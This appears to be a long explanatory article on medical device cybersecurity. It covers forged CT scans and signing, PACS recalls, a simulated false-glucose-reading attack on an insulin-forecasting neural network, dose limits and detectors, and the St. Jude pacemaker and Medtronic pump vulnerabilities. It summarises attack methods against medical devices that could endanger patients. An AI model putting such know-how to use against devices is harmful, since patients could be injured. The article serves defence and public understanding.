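A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, that changes if even one voxel is altered. If the scanner computes a scan's hash at capture, the hospital can recompute it years later and compare the two to check whether the file has changed. Finlayson and colleagues suggested this kind of hashing in their *Science* article. The hospital has to keep the hashes in a separate system, since an attacker who can change both a scan and its stored hash can replace the hash with one that matches the altered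 scan.

A digital signature avoids that problem. The scanner combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered scan, so the signature can safely be stored in the file. The DICOM standard already has a place for it, and Mirsky and colleagues consider signing by the scanner the best way to detect their attack.

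| Protection | What it stops or reveals | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Stops reading and alteration between machines | Alter the scan before it leaves or after it arrives |
| Hash stored at capture | Reveals any later change to the file | Alter the scan before hashing, or replace the stored hash as well |
| Signature by the scanner | Reveals any later change to the file | Alter the scan before signing, steal the secret key, or take over a viewer so that it shows a false image |

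All three protections depend on the scanner. If malicious software on its workstation adds a false tumour to a scan before the signing step, the scan will still receive a valid signature. Mirsky and colleagues note that hospitals rarely update the software on CT scanners, and that in 2018 the US government disclosed flaws in a Philips model that an attacker could exploit with little skill. More recently, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) reported a recall caused by a login weakness in a server used with the scanners.

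#### Why hospitals have been slow to adopt them

Much of the delay in adopting encryption comes from old equipment. A hospital may have scanners, databases and web portals of very different ages, and some cannot handle it. Some hospitals also assume that they do not need encryption because their archive has no direct connection to the internet.

Signatures require even more coordination. The scanner has to sign each scan, every viewer has to check the signature, and somebody has to manage the keys. A new scanner that signs its scans doesn't protect them if the hospital's viewers ignore the signatures. Compressing or converting a scan also changes the file, so the hospital needs a way to sign the new version or staff will see constant warnings. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues knew of suppliers that offered signatures but had not seen a PACS that used them.

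They also looked at watermarks, which are faint signals hidden in an image. Tampering would damage the signal, so a watermark could show which part of a scan someone had changed. The team found no medical product that used one, possibly because the signal adds noise to an image that a doctor has to interpret.

Older archived scans and most scans that arrive on a disc from another clinic have no signature. A hospital might check these with software that looks for traces of forgery. Mirsky and colleagues tried a method that recognises the noise pattern of a camera's sensor, but it did not work on their altered scans without adaptation. A CT scanner calculates its images from X-ray measurements, and the calculation changes the noise. Detectors designed for photographs therefore need separate testing on CT scans.

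Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports on new cybersecurity guidelines from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Four of the guidelines' authors discussed them at the society's 2026 meeting.

### The IntelePACS recall

In November 2026, a flaw in a commercial archive showed how an attacker might reach stored scans without entering the building. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA had issued a Class 2 recall of IntelePACS, made by Intelerad Medical Systems. Class 2, the middle of the FDA's three grades, covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm.

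The flaw allowed an attacker to hijack a logged-in administrator's session, then change or delete patients' studies and lock other users out. The damage could be large because an administrator controls so much. A summary of the product's FDA clearance published by Innolitics describes a web interface through which one administrator can manage hundreds or thousands of users.

Hospitals could continue to use the software. Intelerad told them to restrict access while it prepared a fix, and Yesil advises them to review administrators' privileges immediately. He mentions no known misuse of the flaw, including to forge a tumour, but does not say that anyone has ruled it out. An attacker with such access could do harm much more simply, for example by deleting a scan before an operation.

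Other imaging products have had similar problems with logins:

- GE HealthCare's Centricity Universal Viewer could expose users' login details on the local computer. The FDA notice quoted in Radiology Business' *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers* warns that an intruder might "impact system availability and/or manipulate data". Iversen (2026), in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*, reports that GE identified the flaw and that it affects versions 7.0 to 7.0 SP2.0.1.
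- Sante PACS Server sent login details without encryption, as HIPAA Journal's *Remotely Exploitable Critical Vulnerability Identified in Santesoft Sante PACS Server* explains. The maker has fixed the flaw.
- Orthanc, a free DICOM server that hospitals use worldwide, had a critical authentication flaw, described in SecurityWeek's *Orthanc Server Vulnerability Poses Risk to Medical Data, Healthcare Operations*.

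A flaw in shared code can affect many products. In July 2026, the manufacturer Philips was following a US government advisory about DCMTK, a toolkit for handling DICOM files. Philips' *Security Advisories* (2026) describes the toolkit as extensively used in medical imaging software.

Encryption in transit would protect the passwords that Sante's server sent but would not stop someone who had taken over an IntelePACS administrator's session. If scanners signed their scans and viewing software checked the signatures, radiologists would learn that someone had altered an image. Signatures would not restore a deleted scan or a hospital's access to a locked archive.

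## False glucose readings and the insulin dose

A false glucose reading can lead to an insulin injection within minutes, at home, with only the patient to question it, whereas a forged CT scan has to get past a doctor before anyone operates. Elnawawy and colleagues traced the path from a glucose monitor to an insulin dose and simulated an attack that changes the readings on their way to the phone. Security researchers call this false data injection. It is an evasion attack through another company's device, so the maker of the model cannot prevent it just by securing its own software.

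### The simulated attack

The diabetes app in the researchers' scenario is DreaMed Advisor Pro. Its maker keeps the algorithm secret, so they instead attacked a published model that forecasts glucose from the patient's recent data. The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in order and carries a running summary from each one to the next.

The team used part of OhioT1DM, a public dataset, covering six people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make insulin, over eight weeks. Each wore a continuous glucose monitor that took a reading about every five minutes, which gave roughly 10,000 samples per person for training and 2,500 for testing. The team attacked a separate model for each patient and one trained on all six.

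They assumed that the attacker:

- can change the monitor's readings, using known flaws in Bluetooth
- can read, but not change, the finger-prick results, meals and insulin doses stored on the patient's phone
- does not know the model's structure or parameters and has not seen its training data.

The false readings came from URET, a toolkit that tries permitted changes to an input, ranks them by the model's loss, and keeps the most damaging ones. A real attacker would therefore have to test many inputs on the model or on a good copy of it. That still counts as a black-box attack, but it would be hard to do against a closed commercial app.

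The team limited the false readings to values a human body could produce. Glucose counts as high above 125 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in a person who is fasting and above 180 two hours after a meal, so the false readings had to fall between 125 and 499 in the fasting test and between 180 and 499 in the after-meal test. The upper limit was the highest reading in the dataset. The changes could still be large. A true reading of 75 has to rise by at least 50 in the fasting test, so the attack has more in common with a forged tumour than with faint noise on an X-ray.

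Before the attack, the models' forecasts had a root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, of about 18 mg/dL. The table shows how often the attack made a model forecast high glucose, from the patient most resistant to the attack to the least resistant.

| True state | Fasting test | After-meal test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose, forecast as high | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
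| Low glucose, forecast as high | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

The attack succeeded less often after meals because it had to push the forecast past 180 instead of 125.

The team simulated these attacks on recorded data, without involving patients or attacking a live Bluetooth link. They measured errors in glucose forecasts, not in insulin doses. The experiment assumed that the attacker had already compromised the Bluetooth connection, although the paper says it demonstrates this step. In 2024, the team knew of no real attack on a glucose management system.

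They suggested that some patients were harder to attack because a rich history had produced a more robust model. In a follow-up, *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) ran the attack on the dataset's other six patients and found a similar spread. Two of the three most resistant patients also had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in their genuine data. With only 12 patients, this pattern is a hypothesis to test on a larger group.

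### From a false reading to a dose

Suppose a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL, but the app receives a reading of 180. The target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by about 40. A simple correction dose is

dose = (reading − target) / fall per unit = (180 − 120) / 40 = 1.5 units

Those 1.5 units should lower the patient's true glucose by 60, from 110 to 50 mg/dL. Elnawawy and colleagues count anything under about 70 to 80 as low. With the true reading, which is already below the target, the patient would have taken no correction dose.

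*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) explains that insulin can take up to six hours to act fully, so dose calculations also subtract insulin from earlier doses that has not yet acted. This stops the app from recommending another 1.5 units five minutes later, but it does not help for long if the false readings continue. Once half the first dose has acted, the patient's true glucose is about 80. If the app still receives a reading of 180, it calculates 1.5 units, subtracts the 0.75 still active and recommends another 0.75. Together, the two doses would lower the patient's glucose from 110 to 20.

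The arithmetic assumes that every unit of insulin has the same effect. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) warns that simulations built on this assumption cannot reliably predict how the body responds to severe low glucose, for example by releasing its own glucose. The figure of 20 is therefore not a forecast for a real patient. The patient is still clearly in danger, because insulin cannot be removed from the body once it has been delivered. Venugopalan and colleagues note that severe low glucose can cause unconsciousness, seizures and, within hours, death.

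False readings that look normal can also do harm. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a study of how to detect false sensor data, distinguishes between attacks that hide real alarms and attacks that raise false ones until clinicians stop trusting the monitor. A patient whose glucose falls to 50 at night might sleep through it if the phone receives readings of 100. Elnawawy and colleagues tested only attacks that made glucose look high.

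### What the model adds

The worked dose above involved no machine learning, and any calculator would have produced the same error. *Threats and Security Strategies for IoMT Infusion Pumps* (2025), a review, cites research in which manipulated sensor data disrupted a PID controller in an insulin pump. A PID controller is a simple feedback rule that sets the dose based on how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing.

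The simulation suggests that a model may be harder to mislead than a simple rule. In the after-meal test, every false reading was at least 180, so a rule that used the latest false reading as its forecast would have predicted high glucose almost every time. The recurrent network predicted high glucose for only 28% of one patient's low readings, possibly because it also used insulin doses and meals, which the attacker could not change. Elnawawy and colleagues did not run the same false readings through a plain calculator, so their study does not show how much of the danger comes from the model.

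A model makes errors harder to spot, because a patient can check a correction dose with pencil and paper but not a neural network's forecast. A network also takes in more kinds of data, often from more devices, and each connection gives an attacker another place to tamper.

Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin delivery system used deep neural networks, because nobody can inspect how the networks reach a forecast and a wrong one could kill. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan et al., 2025) still described the automated systems on the market as not using machine learning. The attack on a neural network was therefore relevant mainly to apps that recommend a dose. False readings were also a risk for the automated systems, which can deliver insulin without the user's approval.

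### The devices behind 20 authorised products

Elnawawy and colleagues also asked how an attacker might reach the 20 FDA-authorised products in their survey. For each one, they identified the compatible sensors, connections and operating systems, then searched research papers and public databases for known weaknesses. Their table lists a weakness in the connected equipment for nine products and none for another four. The remaining seven use no sensors from other companies, although five of them use the internet, Bluetooth or both.

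A medical product can be vulnerable because of the equipment used with it. IDx-DR, for example, checks retina photographs for diabetic eye disease. The team found no known flaw in its compatible camera, but the camera came with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known flaws. Malicious software on that computer could alter the photographs before they reached the model. The developer had assessed the security of its own software but not of the camera.

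The survey supports the glucose attack less directly. It lists no known sensor flaw in the three diabetes products it covers, so the scenario depends on general weaknesses in Bluetooth, which two of the products use. The third, d-Nav, receives its data through a cloud service.

Some of the published attacks also don't closely match the products they were cited for. For WellDoc BlueStar, a diabetes app that works with numbers, the cited attack targeted a model that reads retina photographs. The team defended its choice of stand-in model partly by saying that d-Nav used a similar network, but a year later Mitra and colleagues listed d-Nav under reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which action works best. Outsiders can misjudge what is inside a closed product. Mitra and colleagues also count differently, finding 11 of 15 devices exposed, because they use a revised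 list that includes weaknesses in phone software.

The products' public summaries contain little about security, and the team recorded no security risk assessment for 11 of the 20. Across authorised machine-learning devices more widely, they found that the documents for over 80% described either no assessment or an inadequate one. By April 2025, Mitra and colleagues put the figure at over 65% and saw growing awareness among manufacturers. Manufacturers may have done assessments that the public summaries don't mention, since a summary need not contain everything they submitted.

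Bad input is already a common problem without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse-event reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2024. About 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed findings. One recall affected 126,271 units because the Android app of the Dario glucose monitoring system could record the same reading twice. Mitra and colleagues also found recalls of insulin pumps over wireless security flaws.

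### Why standard risk assessments miss the chain

Elnawawy and colleagues argue that the usual methods of assessing risk do not work well when a product depends on a chain of other companies' devices. They use the glucose system to show what each method overlooks:

- **STRIDE**, from Microsoft, sorts threats into six types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An intercepted Bluetooth message, altered firmware and electromagnetic interference all count as tampering. The label does not show how the attacker got in or which device needs fixing.
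- **FMEA** (failure modes and effects analysis) examines how each component could fail and what would happen next. The team say that it concentrates on single components and does not follow a false reading through the phone and the cloud to the model's forecast.
- **CVSS** (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates the severity of software flaws. A flaw that puts a system out of action gets the same rating in a glucose system as in a web application, although losing the glucose system could do a patient permanent harm.

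Some of this criticism is about how people use the methods. An analyst could draw the whole glucose system and apply STRIDE to every connection in it. CVSS also has "environmental" ratings that adjust a score to local conditions, although the team objects that assessors set these ratings inconsistently.

Their argument is strongest for combinations of flaws, such as a phone that leaks data and a glucose meter that lets an outsider write false readings, because none of the three methods requires an analyst to look for them. But the team reasoned from one example and did not have analysts try the methods on real products, so they have not measured how often the methods miss a serious risk.

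### Working backwards from the harm

Mitra and colleagues build their tools around STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), which starts with the harm and works back to its causes. For an insulin app, an analyst might go through it like this:

1. Name the loss to prevent, such as the patient's death.
2. Name the hazard that could cause it, such as very low glucose.
3. List the actions that control the patient's glucose, such as delivering insulin.
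4. Work out when each action is unsafe, for example when the patient's glucose is already normal, and which false inputs could trigger it.
5. Set rules to prevent that, such as requiring a second measurement before a large dose.

The analyst has to know every device and connection that could supply a false input. SAM, one of the group's tools, provides a template diagram of a medical system and questionnaires about its parts. It then searches a public database for known flaws and uses a large language model to describe how an attacker might exploit them. A companion tool, MedAIScout, searches the research literature for attacks on the type of model a product uses, and found relevant ones for four of the five products the group tried.

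SAM produced a scenario for d-Nav in which a flaw in a home Wi-Fi router leads to false glucose readings and then to an excessive insulin dose. The scenario is only a written description, and the group did not attack d-Nav. SAM does not account for protections a product already has, so the manufacturer has to rule out the attacks that would fail.

A newer version automates more of the work. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, tried it on five authorised products, including d-Nav and IDx-DR. It identified the technologies named in the product documents with 100% precision, but its list of known flaws had only 63.2% precision, so more than a third of the flaws it retrieved were irrelevant. The attack scenarios were 95.3% accurate, and the slowest took just over three minutes.

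Another language model graded those scenarios, so people who know the products need to check the 95.3%. The figures also don't measure what the tool missed. The tool looks at only the ten most recent database records for each technology, and it cannot retrieve a flaw that nobody has reported. Hallajiyan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that it detects all possible ways to exploit known flaws. Its output is more useful as a quick first list for an engineer to check.

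### Checking the readings

An app could also screen readings for signs of tampering before the model uses them. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary readings look like and flags those that differ, but people with diabetes often have unusual readings. When Elnawawy and colleagues trained a simple detector on all 12 patients for their 2025 study, it missed many of the false readings for a patient whose glucose was often high anyway and who was one of the easiest to attack.

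The team then trained detectors only on the three patients who were hardest to attack. This raised recall, the share of false readings caught, by 27.5% for the simple detector and 16.8% for a second type. The simple detector's precision fell by 5%. A third detector, based on a generative adversarial network, caught every false reading whether the team trained it on three patients or all 12. This alone doesn't show that the detector works well, because one that flags every reading would also catch every false one.

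To decide which patients were hardest to attack, the team had to rate how dangerous each kind of error was. They had no medical specialists to help and chose the ratings themselves. Mistaking low glucose for high, for example, counted 32 times as much as mistaking normal glucose for low. They acknowledge that their choice of ratings could have affected the result.

Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, extended the method to models that predict sepsis and death in hospital. Compared with detectors trained on all patients, recall rose by an average of 16.2% against black-box attacks but only 3.93% against white-box ones. In all these tests, the attacker did not know about the detector or try to avoid it. Athalye and colleagues defeated several image defences with attacks designed to get around them, so these detectors need the same kind of test.

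Even a good detector could give patients too many false alarms. A monitor that takes a reading every five minutes takes 288 a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of them would give the patient about 14 false alarms a day. In the system *ROAST* describes, the patient may review a flagged reading and the monitor may measure again. A new measurement helps little if the attacker still controls the connection and can change that one too.

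### Limiting the dose

If a false reading gets through, limiting the dose could still reduce the harm. In *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (September 2026) propose a system that combines signal repair with a limit on commands. They designed it to defend against an attacker who has stolen a valid login, for example by measuring how long a device's processor takes to check a password. The device would accept this attacker's commands as genuine, so the proposed system checks both who sent a command and whether it is safe for the patient.

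They tested the proposal on heart data and a simulated pacemaker, and mentioned insulin delivery only as a possible extension. To test the signal repair, they used 100 two-second pieces of four electrocardiograms from a public database. They imitated the side effects of an attack on the processor by adding random noise, blanking out a third of a second or adding a regular ripple, then used a neural network to try to restore the original signal. The disturbances lowered a diagnostic model's accuracy from 95.8% to 32.0–52.0%, and the repair raised it to 91.5–94.1%.

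This kind of repair would probably do little against the glucose attack. The network learned to remove noise and fill gaps, but a false reading of 180 looks like an ordinary measurement.

For the limit on commands, the simulated attacker told the pacemaker to pace the heart at 300 beats per minute, and the safety filter reduced this to 140. The filter chooses the permitted command u closest to the requested one, given the current heart rate x:

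0.8(u − 75) ≤ 0.8(x − 75) + 0.8(140 − x)

On the right-hand side, x cancels out and leaves 0.8 × 65, so the rule simplifies to u ≤ 140. With the values the authors chose, the filter is therefore a fixed cap that could have been written in a single line of code. They claim that the filter makes harm from the device mathematically impossible, but that holds only within their simple equation for the heart, and only if a rate of up to 140 is safe for the patient. The whole process took 2.09 milliseconds, but they ran the software on Google Colab, a cloud computing service, not on a pacemaker's processor.

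A fixed cap is much less useful for insulin, because a dose that is right after a large meal can be dangerous before breakfast. The 1.5 units in the worked example would pass any cap that allowed for normal meals. An attacker can also stay under a cap on purpose. *ReLUSyn* (2021) models an attack that makes the neural network controlling an artificial pancreas repeatedly output a dose just below the maximum.

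GlucOS, a system by Venugopalan and colleagues, limits how much extra insulin can build up over time. It calculates doses using both a predictive model designed to anticipate meals and a simple PID controller that responds only to current measurements. The predictive model normally controls the pump, but over a three-hour window its total dose can exceed the PID controller's by no more than three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount the patient needs even without eating. For a patient who needs one unit an hour, that limit is three units. If the expected meal never comes, the body's steady glucose production should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours, although the patient's glucose may still fall too low.

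Seven people used GlucOS to manage their diabetes, and the team also tested it in simulation. Its limit on the insulin dose is designed to contain a faulty or malicious model. The team considered an attacker who serves the patient a meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, so that genuine glucose readings mislead the model. But they assumed that nobody tampers with the glucose sensor. If the sensor gives a falsely high reading, the simple controller also calculates too high a dose, and the limit rises with it.

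Another check in GlucOS might help by comparing the patient's readings with what should happen after each dose. Readings that stayed at 180 after repeated insulin would look suspicious. An attacker who could see the doses, as in the simulation by Elnawawy and colleagues, might avoid this by making the false readings fall at a believable rate. A finger-prick test on a separate meter would be harder to get around because it does not use the compromised connection. If the meter's own screen showed 110 while the app showed 180, the patient would have a reason not to take the insulin.

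## Pacemakers, insulin pumps and the risk of patching them

A patient cannot refuse a radio command sent straight to a device in the chest, as they could an app's insulin recommendation that they distrust. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, showed that a stranger could command an implantable defibrillator, which monitors the heart's rhythm and gives a strong shock if the heart stops pumping blood effectively. Doctors adjust the device by radio, using a computer called a programmer. The team studied these signals with an oscilloscope and a software radio, which lets a computer generate radio signals, and then sent their own commands.

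The defibrillator carried out commands without checking who had sent them. The team could read stored patient data, change settings, switch off treatment and trigger the kind of shock doctors use to start a dangerous heart rhythm when testing a device. They tested a single model in a laboratory, with no patient involved. Their equipment worked only within a few centimetres, so an attacker would almost have had to touch the patient.

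### Letting doctors in and keeping strangers out

Protecting an implant with a password could be dangerous, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering. An emergency doctor in a remote hospital may need to switch off an implant or order a shock within moments. Nobody there will know the patient's password, and a complicated login could delay treatment.

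An implant's battery is another constraint. Radio messages and security checks both use power, and when the battery runs out, a surgeon has to replace the device. An attacker can therefore do harm just by keeping the radio busy. Halperin and colleagues proposed a small circuit powered by the incoming radio signal, so that the implant could check the identity of whoever is contacting it without using its own battery.

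Many manufacturers chose a simpler solution and made access depend on physical proximity. Green describes a system in which the doctor must first hold a short-range wand against the patient's chest before the implant will accept commands from further away for a limited time. An emergency team can do this immediately. A stranger could too, but only from within a few inches, so even a stolen programmer would be of little use from across a room.

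Limiting the commands a device accepts, as with the cap on heart rate that Ohemeng and Sheldon proposed for pacemakers, would also spare doctors from using passwords. It wouldn't stop an attacker from switching treatment off, because doctors sometimes need to use that command.

### A security report and a bet against the shares

In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical lacked basic security. The findings came from MedSec, a cybersecurity company. Muddy Waters had taken a short position in St. Jude, so it would profit if the share price fell, and MedSec's pay depended partly on those profits. The shares fell by as much as 10% on the day of the report, according to Pressman (2016) in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*.

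The report focused on Merlin@home, a home transmitter that reads data from the patient's implant by radio and sends it to the doctor. MedSec had used altered transmitters to demonstrate two attacks. One made an implant malfunction, apparently by pacing the heart at a dangerous rate, and the other drained its battery. Muddy Waters claimed that unskilled hackers could carry out these attacks from about 50 feet away. The affected products had brought in 46% of St. Jude's revenue in 2015, and Muddy Waters predicted a recall that would halt their sale for at least two years.

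Security researchers normally tell the manufacturer first and publish later. Muddy Waters argued that a private warning would have been useless, because the US Department of Homeland Security had investigated St. Jude's devices in 2014 and serious flaws apparently remained. SecurityWeek reported that MedSec's chief executive also feared St. Jude would hide the problem, although MedSec admitted that the arrangement was also good for its business. The two firms withheld the technical details that an attacker would need.

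St. Jude Medical (2016) called the report "false and misleading" the next day. It said that an implanted device's radio reaches only about 7 feet, that draining the battery would take hundreds of hours of continuous signals with the patient always in range, and that the device would vibrate to warn of a low battery. It also said that most of the findings applied to transmitters with outdated software, and that a screenshot offered as proof of a malfunction showed a pacemaker working normally with no leads attached.

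Researchers at the University of Michigan also doubted the evidence for the malfunction, but their check was inconclusive. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that a real attack might have produced the same screenshot, and Muddy Waters replied that outsiders could hardly confirm an attack without the details it had withheld. In September, St. Jude sued both firms and others for defamation, the Star Tribune reported.

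That autumn, Green joined a team of specialists who tested MedSec's most serious claim. The team was not neutral, because Muddy Waters' lawyers had hired it. The specialists watched MedSec use an altered home transmitter to make a defibrillator deliver shocks, and measured the shocks at the device's leads. They then used MedSec's software to alter a second transmitter themselves, and sent commands to the defibrillator from several feet away. This took them less than three hours.

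The defibrillator had not required anybody to come close first, and it checked the sender's identity only weakly. St. Jude's implants were more exposed in one respect than the model Halperin and colleagues had tested eight years earlier, because their newer radio had a longer range.

### What the regulators confirmed

*Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified in St. Jude Medical's Implantable Cardiac Devices* (Payne, 2017) reproduces the FDA's notice of 9 January 2017. The agency confirmed that somebody could alter a home transmitter and use it to change an implant's commands, which could drain the battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. It knew of no patients who had been harmed. St. Jude had prepared a software fix that each transmitter would install automatically.

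In *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), the US cybersecurity agency CISA described a related flaw and credited MedSec with finding it. The system did not verify the identities of the transmitter and the company's server when they communicated, so a remote attacker might have been able to interfere with their messages. CISA rated the flaw's severity 8.9 out of 10 but judged that exploiting it would take a highly skilled attacker.

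By then, patients had received conflicting advice. In the Muddy Waters report, a heart-rhythm specialist at the University of Chicago, who was also MedSec's medical adviser and a member of its board, recommended that his patients unplug their transmitters. The FDA told patients to keep them plugged in, because the fix would arrive through the transmitters and because the agency judged that the benefits of home monitoring outweighed the risk. Unplugging had some logic in August 2016, when no fix existed, but by January anyone still following that advice was missing both the monitoring and the repair.

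In April 2017, the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude. According to Mondaq, the agency found that the company had failed to include the results of an outside security assessment in its own risk ratings. This makes St. Jude's denial look worse, because St. Jude had cited its independent security reviews as evidence that the devices were safe.

### Was it right to sell the findings?

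MedSec was right about the central flaw, but some of the claims most likely to alarm investors were exaggerated. The claimed 50-foot range is hard to reconcile with St. Jude's figure of 7 feet or with the several feet in the specialists' test. CISA thought an attacker would need high skill, whereas Muddy Waters had spoken of low-level hackers. In January 2017, RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, noted that the predicted recall and halt in sales had not happened. The pacemaker recall in August consisted of a software update.

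MedSec stood to earn more if St. Jude's share price fell, so it had a motive to exaggerate, while St. Jude had a motive to play the problem down. Patients had to choose between their accounts for more than four months. MedSec could instead have taken its findings confidentially to the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security, which would have addressed its fear that St. Jude would suppress them. The best argument for MedSec's approach is that publicity may have forced a faster repair, but one case can't show whether it did. No court ruled on the dispute because the companies settled in February 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*.

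Other manufacturers besides St. Jude had problems. The security firm WhiteScope bought implants, home monitors and programmers at auction for $15 to $3,000 each, RAPS reports. It found weaknesses shared by several manufacturers' systems, including unencrypted firmware and passwords built into the software. WhiteScope did not name the companies. It counted thousands of vulnerabilities, but that count includes known flaws in third-party software and doesn't show how many an attacker could use against a patient.

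### Fourteen failed pacemakers

In *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), issued on 29 August, the FDA announced new firmware for 465,000 St. Jude pacemakers in the United States. The BBC put the worldwide number at 745,000, according to SC Magazine. RAPS calls the update the first FDA recall over a cybersecurity risk. The recall was a repair, and patients kept their pacemakers.

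CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) lists three flaws, all of which required an attacker to be near the patient:

- An attacker could get around the check on who was sending commands (severity 7.5).
- The pacemaker did not limit how often a signal could wake its radio, so an attacker could run down the battery (5.3).
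- Two older models sent patient information without encryption (3.1).

The second flaw made it possible in principle to drain the battery, though not necessarily as easily as Muddy Waters had claimed. The new firmware requires any device that contacts the pacemaker to prove that it is authorised, and it limits the commands the pacemaker accepts by radio.

A health professional has to install the firmware in person. The update takes about three minutes, during which the pacemaker runs in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. Updates can go wrong, and the FDA published the failure rates St. Jude had seen in earlier ones. The last column of the table shows those rates multiplied by 465,000.

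| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases if every US patient has the update |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Loss of diagnostic data | None reported | No estimate |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

The 0.003% figure is rounded, so the 14 failures could be anywhere from 12 to 16, and the new update might have been more or less reliable than the earlier ones. The failures would not necessarily be fatal, because some patients' hearts beat adequately without a pacemaker for a while, and a clinic can pace the others temporarily. A patient whose pacemaker had stopped for good would still need an operation to replace it.

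Those 14 had to be weighed against a hacking risk with no known victim. If attacks always came to light, a standard statistical rule of thumb would put the past risk at no more than about 3 victims among 465,000 patients. But an attack might go unnoticed, because when someone with heart disease dies suddenly, the disease is the natural explanation and a doctor may have no reason to suspect the implant. Past experience was also a doubtful guide after August 2016, when the existence of the flaws became public.

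The update carries a one-time risk of complete failure of about 1 in 33,000, while refusing it leaves the patient exposed to attack for as long as the pacemaker lasts. If the pacemaker lasts another eight years, the two risks are equal when the chance of an equally damaging attack is about 1 in 267,000 a year, or fewer than two victims a year across all the US patients. The two risks probably balance at an even lower rate, because a pacemaker that fails in front of a doctor is much less dangerous than one that fails at home.

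This calculation assumes that attacks happen one at a time. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a single attack that disabled 14,000 pacemakers would have the same expected toll as the update. Green considers a mass attack through a manufacturer's servers the worst scenario, but stresses that it was hypothetical and that MedSec had not claimed to know how to do it. By August 2017, St. Jude had produced a fix for the known flaw in the link between transmitter and server. The pacemaker update therefore mainly protected against a skilled attacker nearby, and added some safety if an attacker ever took control of a transmitter.

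### How doctors and patients were to decide

The FDA advised doctors to discuss the update with patients at their next regular visit, rather than telling every patient to have it. It also advised them to consider how much the patient depends on the pacemaker, how old the device is and what the patient prefers. Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity gave the same advice. Neither gave a numerical estimate of the risk of an attack, since nobody had a reliable one.

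The age of the device matters because an old pacemaker will soon need replacing anyway, and pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 already had the new firmware. A patient a few months from replacement would take the full risk of the update for very little protection.

Dependence on the pacemaker is harder to weigh, because a patient whose heart cannot manage without it has more to lose from both a failed update and an attack. The FDA's advice for these patients was mostly about where to do the update, and it suggested a facility with temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker at hand. For all patients, doctors were to save the settings beforehand and check afterwards that the device had left backup mode.

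The FDA and Abbott both advised against removing a working pacemaker as a precaution. Removal would expose the patient to surgical risks, while a three-minute firmware update in a clinic could reduce the risk of a cyberattack.

In April 2018, Abbott extended the security update to defibrillators, more than 350,000 of which were implanted in patients, according to JD Supra. The choice was easier here because the new firmware also dealt with an unrelated battery defect. Lithium deposits could make the battery fail early, and Cardiovascular Business' *Firmware upgrade fixes battery, cybersecurity issues with Abbott’s ICDs, CRT-Ds* reports that this was linked to at least two deaths, but reports no unauthorised access to any patient's device. The manufacturing fault had therefore done more known harm than the security flaws, and patients had good reason to accept the update even if the risk of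 an attack was negligible.

### Insulin pumps that could not be updated

Medtronic's older MiniMed insulin pumps presented a different choice because the company could not fix them with new software. In *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect to a pump by radio and change its settings. An attacker could deliver too much insulin, causing dangerously low blood sugar, or stop delivery, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The attacker commands the pump directly, so the attack doesn't require a false glucose reading or a prediction model.

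The recall covered 11 models or groups of models, three of which Medtronic sold only outside the United States. About 4,000 US patients were using affected pumps, according to the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019). The FDA recommended that they switch to a better-protected model, and Medtronic provided alternative pumps.

The FDA had advised against removing pacemakers, but it could recommend replacing every insulin pump because patients wear the pumps outside the body. Replacing one requires a prescription and some training but no surgery. The evidence of danger was no stronger for the pumps, since the agency knew of no patient harmed by an attack on either device, so the easier replacement is enough to explain the firmer advice.

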